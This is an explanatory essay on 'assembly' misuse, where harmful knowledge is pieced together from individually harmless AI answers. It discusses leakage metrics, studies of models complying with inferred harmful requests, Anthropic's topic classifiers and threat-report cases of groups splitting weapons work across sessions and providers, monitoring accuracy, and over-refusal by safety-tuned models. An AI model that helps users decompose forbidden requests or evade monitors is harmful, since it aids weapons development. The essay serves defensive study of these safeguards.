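Once a capable model has learned a subject, developers depend mostly on checking what users ask and what the model answers. These checks stop nearly all harmful requests that a user states outright. They are much less effective when someone collects the same information from several acceptable answers, or when the harmful request is unstated and the model has to infer it.

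### Eight answers about a raffle

Suppose a chatbot has been given the winning number in a raffle with 256 tickets and must not reveal it, but it answers yes-or-no questions about the number, such as whether it is even or whether it is above 128. If the questions are well chosen, each answer rules out half of the remaining tickets, and the eighth leaves only the winner. Yet each answer on its own fits 128 tickets, so a reviewer who checked the answers one at a time would correctly conclude that none of them gave away the winner.

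Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a way to measure this kind of harm. Tests of jailbreaking usually look at one response and ask whether it is forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues ask how much more confident an observer has become in a forbidden conclusion after seeing all the responses. If the observer's confidence in the correct answer was *p*₀ at the start and is *p*₁ afterwards, the leakage is

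*p*₁ × log₂(*p*₁ / *p*₀).

The logarithm measures how many times over the confidence has doubled. Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by *p*₁ because a rise from 10% to 90% is much more dangerous than one from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold. The first counts as 2.85 bits of leakage and the second as about 0.03. In the raffle, the leakage grows like this:

| Answers received | Tickets left | Confidence in the winner | Leakage in bits |
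|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 0.8% | 0.008 |
| 4 | 16 | 6% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 4 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 50% | 3.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 100% | 8 |

More than half of the leakage comes with the last answer, which looks no different from the first.

A real question may have several forbidden answers, and a model may reply differently each time. The full definition therefore takes an average over every history *h* of questions and replies that could occur:

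expected leakage = Σₕ P(*h*) Σₐ *p*(*a* | *h*) log₂[*p*(*a* | *h*) / *p*(*a*)].

The second sum includes only the forbidden answers *a*, so the defence has not failed if the observer becomes certain of something harmless, even something false.

### Why a limit on each answer is not enough

A developer who limits how much each answer leaks could still underestimate the total by adding up the separate figures. For somebody who starts with all 256 tickets, each of the eight answers alone leaks about 0.008 bits. These add up to about 0.06 bits, but the eight answers together leak 8 bits, which is 128 times as much.

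The sum goes wrong because the same answer is worth more to somebody who already knows more. A person who is down to two tickets goes from 50% to 100% confidence with one more answer, a leakage of 1 bit. Glukhov and colleagues therefore set the limit for the worst case, across a range of possible starting beliefs. If no single answer can leak more than ε, they prove that the total for *k* answers is at most

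*k*ε + *D*,

where *D* allows for dependence between the answers. It is zero when one true value fixes all of them, as the winning number does here. Among people who consider all the remaining tickets equally likely, the worst case for one answer is 1 bit. The bound for eight answers is then 8 bits, exactly what the raffle gives away. Every answer can respect the limit while the secret comes out in full.

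To keep the total for eight questions to 1 bit, the developer would have to limit each answer to 1/8 of a bit. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple defence that does this by returning blank replies at random. In the raffle, the model could answer only one question in eight, or one in a hundred if users could ask a hundred questions. Honest users would lose answers at the same rate, because the defence cannot distinguish them from other users.

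This limit is far too strict for most people. Somebody who started with all 256 tickets and asked eight questions would gain only about 0.02 bits on average. But somebody who was down to two tickets and had eight chances to get the last answer would gain about 0.66 bits. The developer cannot relax the limit much without knowing what the user already knows.

Any defence that limits leakage in this way also limits what some legitimate users can learn. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a user wants to learn something very close to a forbidden conclusion, each answer can teach them little more than ε. Users whose interests are further from that conclusion can learn more. The defence would therefore mainly hinder people such as vaccine researchers, whose questions most resemble an attacker's.

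Glukhov and colleagues compare this problem to the history of privacy research. After work such as Sweeney's showed that removing names was not enough to protect privacy, researchers developed differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to answers so that no one person's data has much influence on them. The comparison is helpful, but a statistics office knows what is in its database, whereas an AI developer cannot list every dangerous conclusion or know what each user believes. Checking every combination of questions also quickly becomes impractical. The mathematics is more useful for explaining why separate checks fail than for deciding where to set a threshold. It also measures only confidence in a conclusion, which was far from the only difficulty for Active Site's novices.

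### Requests that a model has to infer

Sometimes the pieces arrive together in one long prompt. A check on that prompt could catch them, but only if it detects what they add up to. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from a public test set and presented each in four ways. One version stated the request outright. In the other three, the model had to infer it from separate pieces of text, with a different amount of reasoning needed in each. The prompt contained either no unrelated text or up to 64,000 tokens of it.

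An automated judge scored each response from 1 to 5 for how fully it carried out the harmful request. Fu and colleagues counted every score below 5 as safe, even when the model had partly answered, so these figures are upper limits on how often the models refused. The figures for inferred requests are averages of the three versions.

| Model | Stated outright, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no other text | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
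|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 72% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92% | 36% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| Average of all 15 models | 95% | 55% | 42% |

Being good at combining facts does not seem to make a model good at detecting when the combination is dangerous. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Claude Opus 4 on Greenblatt's two-hop questions, but here it gave far fewer safe responses than either Claude model.

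The models might have given fewer unsafe answers if they had failed to understand the prompts. To test their understanding, Fu and colleagues built matching prompts with harmless objectives. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-20b worked out at least 95% of the harmless objectives at every length. In the hardest version with 64,000 tokens, it worked out all of them but gave a safe response to only 40% of the harmful ones. So it could usually combine the pieces, and it often complied when the result was harmful.

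More reasoning made responses safer. With 64,000 tokens of text, GPT-oss-120b responded safely 12% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting, 40% at the middle one and 63% at the highest. Fu and colleagues also read the smaller model's written reasoning on prompts of 16,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, 73% of its responses were unsafe because it had not recognised the objective as harmful. At the highest setting, this fell to 13%. That suggests part of the problem is attention, which developers can improve with more computing, although many responses were still unsafe at the highest setting.

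Stricter training also helped, but it led to many more refusals of harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues compared a small open-weight model with two versions that other researchers had trained to be safer. The original responded safely to 34% of the inferred requests, and the safer versions to 82% and 55%. But the original refused only 1.6% of a set of harmless prompts, while the safer versions refused 41% and 36%.

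The study is only partly about harmless knowledge. Fu and colleagues ensured that no single piece stated the whole request, but they acknowledge that some pieces may still have hinted at harmful intent. If models miss an objective despite such hints, they would probably do worse with pieces that contain none. But the judge did not measure whether the responses would help anyone more than a search engine would, so the results provide little evidence about uplift. Newer models may do better, since the ones in the study were several months old by the summer of 2026.

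A check on one model also cannot detect how its answers are used elsewhere. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2025) reports that harmless outputs of a strong model can help a weaker one with harmful tasks. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training a weaker model on such outputs can have a similar effect. To prevent this, a developer has to consider withholding some answers that are harmless in themselves.

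### Blocking nearly all of biology

Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but with extra safeguards that allow general release. Anthropic already had classifiers that blocked a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company said it was no longer certain these were enough, because it was concerned about well-resourced groups doing high-risk research and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. One such task was a design problem in gene therapy, which requires skills that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

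Anthropic therefore kept the narrow classifiers and added others that respond to whole topics. At launch, the new ones blocked almost all biology questions, and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 where the classifiers step in, and about the same as Mythos 5 elsewhere. In the company's early data, the new classifiers, which also cover cybersecurity and some other subjects, affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

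Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes biology questions as lying on a scale from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with dual-use questions in between. The classifier blocks harmful and dual-use questions, as well as a safety margin of questions that are very likely benign. Anthropic released the model with an extremely wide margin because making the classifier more precise first would have taken weeks or months.

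A broad classifier has a great advantage against assembly because it only has to recognise the subject, so nobody has to work out in advance which piece will matter. It reduces what the strongest model leaks about a whole field, which leaves less to combine. Falling back to a weaker model limits the inconvenience to honest users, but the protection is then only as good as the gap between the two models, because somebody can still collect whatever the weaker one will explain.

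Even so, most of the people affected are innocent. Suppose one biology question in 100,000 comes from somebody planning harm. A classifier that caught every such question and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would block about 1,000 ordinary questions for each harmful one. Fable 5's classifier blocked far more than 1% at launch.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's training rules, asked its staff and outside experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology questions fell back to another model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the 85% more narrowly, as the reduction for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The classifier now lets through most questions about interpreting a blood test. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, so Fable is unsuitable for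 professional research in biology. Anthropic has begun giving verified researchers separate access.

Answering elementary questions again probably reveals little, because an observer can learn textbook facts elsewhere and the strong model's answer adds almost nothing to their confidence. It is harder to know whether the narrower classifier misses more questions that matter. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research questions, but it does not give a rate.

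According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers run on every request and review everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory. So they can catch pieces that come together in one conversation, even if the latest message looks innocent. But they look for particular subjects. If beekeeping were the dangerous field, questions about hives would go to the weaker model while questions about joinery went through, just as joinery manuals would pass a filter on training data. A biological project likewise needs skills outside biology, such as statistics and planning.

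### Limiting the detail

OpenAI's safe-completions, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, limit how much detail an answer gives rather than which subjects it covers. In Yuan and colleagues' example, a user asks about setting off fireworks. The model can explain the general safety rules and suggest where a professional would look for the rest, without having to infer whether the user is preparing a display or building explosives.

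Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe answers to dual-use prompts 9 percentage points more often. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a pair that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was again safer on dual-use prompts.

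The results were more mixed on 620 prompts related to biological risk. In the controlled pair, safe-completions were no safer than refusals, but they were about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3. Of its unsafe answers, 14.7% could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

To reduce the risk of assembly, making a model's safety mistakes less serious may be more valuable than making it refuse less often. An answer that contains only general principles leaves the user to find the exact method and to work out what went wrong when it fails. OpenAI's policy sensibly counts troubleshooting as help that can make an answer unsafe. The earlier ten-step calculation showed how much a user gains from being able to detect and repeat a failed step.

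Safe-completions have trouble with pieces that are detailed but harmless. In the beekeeping example, the model might explain what a hive is for without giving its dimensions, then give complete instructions for cutting a joint. General answers can also add up to a specific one, as eight yes-or-no answers did in the raffle example.

With Fable 5, a virologist gets a full answer from a weaker model, even when the question is safe, whereas safe-completions keep the virologist on the stronger model but may leave out detail they need. Fable's approach seems better when the developer does not know which details are dangerous, because it does not depend on judging them one by one. Safe-completions are better when the danger clearly lies in a few specifics. OpenAI's tests scored single answers, so they don't measure how much a user could learn from a series of answers.

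### What a blocked question still costs an attacker

Single-request checks still stop people who simply ask for what they want. In Fu and colleagues' study, all 15 models gave safe responses to every request that was stated outright with no other text. Anthropic reports that when an outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, each in a single message, the model complied with none of them. Without these checks, a chatbot would assemble the knowledge itself and hand over the finished plan.

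Blocking the direct question also makes the task harder. A person who can't ask for the winning ticket has to think of eight questions that divide the tickets well, instead of asking one. That is easy in the raffle, but in a technical field, knowing what to ask is a large part of expertise, as Anthropic's STEM fellows reported. Many of Active Site's novices went wrong even with a chatbot that would discuss the whole task.

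The protection is probably strongest against novices and weakest against trained people, who can break a project into sensible parts and recognise a wrong answer. Trained people are a concern, since Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Protection against novices may also weaken as freely available models get better at planning.

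As the ten-step example showed, one very unreliable step can hold back a whole task. If a classifier reliably withholds help with that step, it does not matter much that it lets the rest through. This works only if the step is recognisable as dangerous, because a check has no good reason to block something ordinary, such as keeping cells alive, even when that is the hard step.

Anthropic aims to make getting around its classifiers slow and difficult enough that it would notice before anyone did so on a large scale, though it doesn't claim to make it impossible. Splitting a project into more questions does give the developer more chances to notice. If each innocent-looking question has a 5% chance of setting off a classifier, independently of the others, eight questions have a 34% chance of setting it off at least once, and forty have an 87% chance. But a student who asks forty similar questions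 for a course is just as likely to set it off. One flag gives the developer little reason to suspect either the student or the person with the dangerous project, and to tell them apart, the developer has to look at each person's questions together.

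## What is gained and lost by judging a whole conversation, account or project?

A developer who judges related requests together can uncover a project that no single request would reveal, but may still be unable to tell what the project is for. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, illustrates both points with activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. This activity included work on weapons, and biological research that could have both medical and military uses.

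### Weapons work in ordinary pieces

Six of the cases concern conventional weapons such as rockets and armed drones. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers on three weapons programmes, and divided the work so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

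In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to help buy goods, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic notes that such activity is hard to identify because requests for price quotes, tender documents and suppliers' details seem "individually mundane". The same user also had Claude write briefings that openly described the aim as avoiding European trade controls. Only a reviewer who saw those briefings as well would have known what the price quotes were for.

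Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a group building tools to steal passwords. The safeguards were less consistent when the group split the work into smaller tasks, but Anthropic gives no figure for those, so the comparison is rough.

The people in the weapons development cases already had relevant expertise and hardware. Their use of Claude is good evidence that skilled teams divide up their work in practice, but it is weak evidence about whether a novice could do the same.

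### Five biology cases

The biology cases are harder to interpret. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries involved.

| Case | What Claude helped with, or was meant to | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant application for research on a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked every exchange about the application |
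| 2 | Planning and analysing research on bird flu | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | A grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox | Let it through |
| 4 | A collection of animal venoms and software to design related molecules | Mostly let it through |
| 5 | Redesigning toxins on a computer | Mostly let it through |

The first investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request about the grant application. Anthropic looked further because the application described civilian researchers but placed their work at a military institute. It found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where the company does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator was back within days. The research also continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its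 written results. The wider investigation revealed who was behind the blocked request but did not stop them for long.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on stronger models block this kind of work, so the whole exchange took place on models that Anthropic considers unable to do expert-level biology. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was mostly clerical. The company is assessing its own product, but its estimate fits what other tests found about models of that generation.

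In the third case, the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so judging the account as a whole would have mixed their requests together. One customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, though the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

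The classifiers mostly let the venom and toxin research through by design, since their purpose is to stop novices from making known weapons. The researcher in the fifth case asked Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports. This looks suspicious, but scientists also have ordinary reasons to be vague about unpublished work. Anthropic banned both accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, so it did not have to decide whether the research was dangerous.

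Even a user's honest account of their intentions might not settle whether the larger project is harmful. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

The cases also don't show how common such projects are, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Even among these, most were ordinary civilian science.

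### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose that one project in 100,000 is harmful, and that a certain kind of request is 1.5 times as likely in a harmful project as in a harmless one. A single such request is almost worthless as evidence, but several of them can be quite strong. The odds that a project is harmful start at 1 to 99,999, and each independent request multiplies them by 1.5. After *n* requests, the odds are

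1.5ⁿ / 99,999.

| Requests of this kind | Chance that the project is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015% |
| 10 | 0.06% |
| 20 | 3% |
| 30 | 66% |
| 40 | 99% |

A check that judges each request separately never gets past the first row. A developer who keeps count of the requests could reach the fourth, even though no later request is more revealing than the first.

In practice, the evidence grows much more slowly because requests are rarely independent. Someone who asks how bees survive the winter may go on to ask about insulation, food stores and damp, whatever their reason for asking the first question. If 30 requests fall into six groups of five, and the last four in each group follow naturally from the first, the 30 provide about as much evidence as six independent requests. The chance that the project is harmful is then about 0.01% instead of 66%.

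The table also leaves out requests that lower the odds that a project is harmful. Suppose the suspicious kind makes up 30% of requests in harmful projects and 20% in harmless ones, which gives the ratio of 1.5. All other requests are then slightly more common in harmless projects (80% against 70%), so each of them lowers the odds by an eighth. A harmful project would need roughly 400 requests, on average, to reach even odds, compared with 29 if every request were of the suspicious kind.

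Honest specialists are a more basic problem, because seeing more requests may not help distinguish them from someone planning harm. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 projects belong to vaccine researchers whose requests look exactly like those of the one harmful project. A monitor that ruled out every other project would still be left with 101, each with about a 1% chance of being the harmful one, however many requests it read. To do better, the developer needs information from outside the conversations, such as who the users are and where they work.

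### From one exchange to a whole project

Developers can combine evidence at several levels. Classifiers like Anthropic's already process the whole conversation, and a human reviewer can recheck whatever they flag. To catch a plan spread over several conversations, the developer has to look at the account's history.

Human investigators can go further and link several accounts to one project. When Anthropic investigated a small team in Russia that was developing software for a swarm of armed drones, it identified nine accounts. Eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work, with no sign of the drones. But when accounts are linked, a mistake can affect more of them. In its weapons development cases, Anthropic banned every account it could connect to the people involved.

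### How well monitoring works

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a detector gains from seeing a user's requests together. The researchers used hazardous questions that leading models refuse and less hazardous ones that the same models answer. A language model split both kinds into smaller questions that seemed harmless, and the detectors had to identify which of these came from the hazardous questions.

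The researchers scored each detector by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen harmful example than to a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, got 0.60 on single questions. It got 0.76 after the researchers trained it on similar examples, which a real developer might not have.

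Brown and colleagues then created artificial users with 10 to 400 past requests each. Their system scored every request separately, kept up to 30 of the most suspicious, and had a model judge those together. It could therefore keep an early request that a system limited to recent ones would have lost.

| Detector | AUC, requests judged singly | AUC, requests judged together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, after extra training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
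| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Seeing the requests together helped the larger model far more, which is encouraging because today's best models are much more capable than Llama 3. But false alarms rose considerably for every detector when harmful requests made up a smaller share of a user's history.

How many harmless users a developer would flag depends on where it sets the threshold, not just on the detector's AUC. To estimate this roughly, suppose that harmful and harmless users' scores both follow bell curves of equal width, and that the developer is willing to flag 1% of harmless users. A detector with an AUC of 0.71 would then catch about 6% of harmful users, and one with an AUC of 0.86 would catch about 21%. Among a million users, ten of them harmful, the better detector would flag about two of the ten, along with about 10,000 harmless users. That might be good enough to decide which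 accounts deserve a second, more careful check, but it would be a terrible basis for automatic bans.

The artificial users also differ from real ones. Each history was a random selection of questions, whereas the steps of a real project fit together, which could make a real project easier to recognise. The harmless users in the test also asked about sensitive subjects. Most chatbot users never do, so the false-alarm rate across a whole service could be lower. But honest virologists may resemble attackers even more closely than the harmless users in the test did.

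Companies publish much less about how well their own monitoring works. Anthropic describes what it found in the five biology cases, but not how many investigations of honest scientists it opened and closed, or how many similar projects it missed.

### Verified access

If honest specialists and attackers ask the same questions, a developer can ask the specialists to prove who they are. Anthropic does this for biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program, and OpenAI has several similar arrangements. The companies have both commercial and safety reasons to distinguish the two groups accurately. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists, so a monitor will have more honest specialists to recognise.

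OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lets organisations apply to use its mainline models for biology. They need a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Approved uses include developing vaccines and diagnostic tests, public-health work and supervised teaching. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of difficulty for some researchers doing beneficial work. That programme gives selected institutions a less restricted version of OpenAI's services.

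OpenAI keeps its most capable biology model, GPT‑Rosalind, for a separate programme. When the model launched in April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that organisations would qualify only if they did legitimate research, worked to improve human health, and had strong security and governance controls. OpenAI's *Request access* page described this stage as a limited release. OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to an update to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

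OpenAI still supervises verified users, but leaves part of the supervision to their employers. Its terms for biology research describe controls against misuse by insiders and a named person who monitors how staff use their access. Organisations must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend their access at any time.

Anthropic has taken a similar approach to computer security. It blocks most cybersecurity work on its generally available models. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access for qualifying professionals. Each level includes Anthropic's most capable models, with classifiers that block less, and security teams can apply for the level that suits their work.

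Verification helps because it reduces the number of people who look suspicious. In the earlier example, 100 vaccine researchers were indistinguishable from one harmful user. If 95 of them verified themselves and the harmful user could not, six projects would remain, and the chance that a given one was harmful would rise from 1% to about 17%. That would justify a careful investigation but not an assumption of guilt.

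Proof of identity is weak evidence of what someone will do later. The biodefence researcher whom American investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax attacks would probably have passed an identity check. Controls inside the institution are more likely to catch such a person, since colleagues can see what happens in the laboratory.

Some honest people will also fail to qualify. OpenAI's biology programmes are for organisations, so a student or independent researcher without an institution is at a disadvantage. By contrast, several of the scientists in Anthropic's five cases had links to real institutions, but those institutions' ties to states or the military were part of what worried the company. Which governments' scientists to trust is partly a political question, and a private company has no special authority to answer it.

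### Stored conversations and mistaken bans

A provider can judge a project as a whole only if it keeps records of what people asked. The method that Brown and colleagues tested stores at most 30 requests per user, which is much less intrusive than storing a complete history. Keeping only the suspicion scores would be more private still, but the provider could not tell from the scores whether two requests fit together, which it needs to know to detect assembly.

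Some customers use AI services under zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their prompts and answers. A hospital or a company with trade secrets has good reasons to want this. Some of the activity in the first biology case went through such a service, which hid its content from Anthropic. Anthropic now considers data retention necessary for offering its models safely in dual-use biology. If other providers agree, researchers will have to give up some confidentiality to use the best models.

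The records can reveal more than misuse. Anthropic notes that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets with defensive value, and argues that such early insight could help governments act before a threat develops. It shares some findings with authorities. But scientists may be alarmed to learn that their unpublished work could reach a foreign state through a chatbot company, and that fear could drive legitimate researchers and other users to services that keep no records.

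A mistaken ban also does more damage than a mistaken block. When Fable 5 blocks an innocent biology question, a weaker model still answers it, but a banned scientist may lose access to every model the company offers, perhaps in the middle of a project.

The scientist may struggle to appeal, for much the same reason that people struggle to challenge the government's mosaic claims in court. The company would be relying on a combination of individually innocent requests, and fully explaining why the combination looked suspicious could help others avoid detection. The process would be fairer if an independent reviewer could examine the records in confidence. Temporary restrictions would also do less harm than permanent bans while an investigation continues.

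### Projects that no single provider can see

Cumulative monitoring is much less effective when a project uses more than one company's models. In the earlier calculation, a provider that saw all 30 suspicious requests would put the chance of harm at 66%. If two providers saw 15 requests each, each would put it at about 0.4%, and if three saw ten each, about 0.06%. This is already a practical problem, since the platform in the first biology case began using other companies' models for questions that Claude would refuse.

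Providers can warn one another, and Anthropic says it shared its findings with the AI companies affected. But one provider must become suspicious before it has anything to share, and at 0.4% neither provider would have much reason to investigate. The companies could detect more by pooling all their users' histories, but this would create an enormous record of what people ask in private, and one company's mistake could lock a person out of all of them. They could instead share information only about accounts that have already failed a careful investigation, which would protect privacy better but miss projects that look innocent to every provider.

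A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no provider monitoring their use, so the developer has to rely on measures taken before release, such as filtering the training data. In one of Anthropic's weapons cases, a Chinese user connected a self-hosted model to the same software that Claude was helping to build. The group in Yemen had built an offline simulation toolkit that would still work after a ban. In both cases, Anthropic could see only part of the project.

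Other developers can also use a monitored model to improve one that nobody monitors. Anthropic reports that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can help with dangerous tasks in biology or computer security, even when the answers contain little about those subjects. Looking at many exchanges together does help the provider here, because it can detect the project by its scale, which no check on a single harmless answer could show. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to one such effort by the Chinese company Alibaba.

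### Controls on materials

Some safeguards work without judging anyone's questions. A person who has assembled all the necessary knowledge still needs materials and a place to work, and suppliers and laboratories can control access to these whether the knowledge came from a chatbot, a library or a university course. Controls on nuclear material work this way, and they remain important even though physicists have been able to design a bomb from public sources since the 1960s.

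Biology is harder because many of the materials have everyday uses. In August 2026, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, proposed a broader biosafety policy in its *Request for Comment*. The current guidelines cover work with artificially made or recombined genetic material. The new policy would cover all biohazards, strengthen each institution's safety committees, and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. It would judge an experiment by its physical hazards, so reviewers would not have to work out which combination of facts made it possible.

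Such rules also have limits. A funder's policy may not reach a private laboratory or one in another country, and controls on new supplies would do little about people who already have what they need. In the bird flu case, Anthropic inferred from the researcher's data that the group probably had physical samples of the virus. Controls on materials will probably work best against people without a laboratory or institution behind them, including most of the novices AI might otherwise help.
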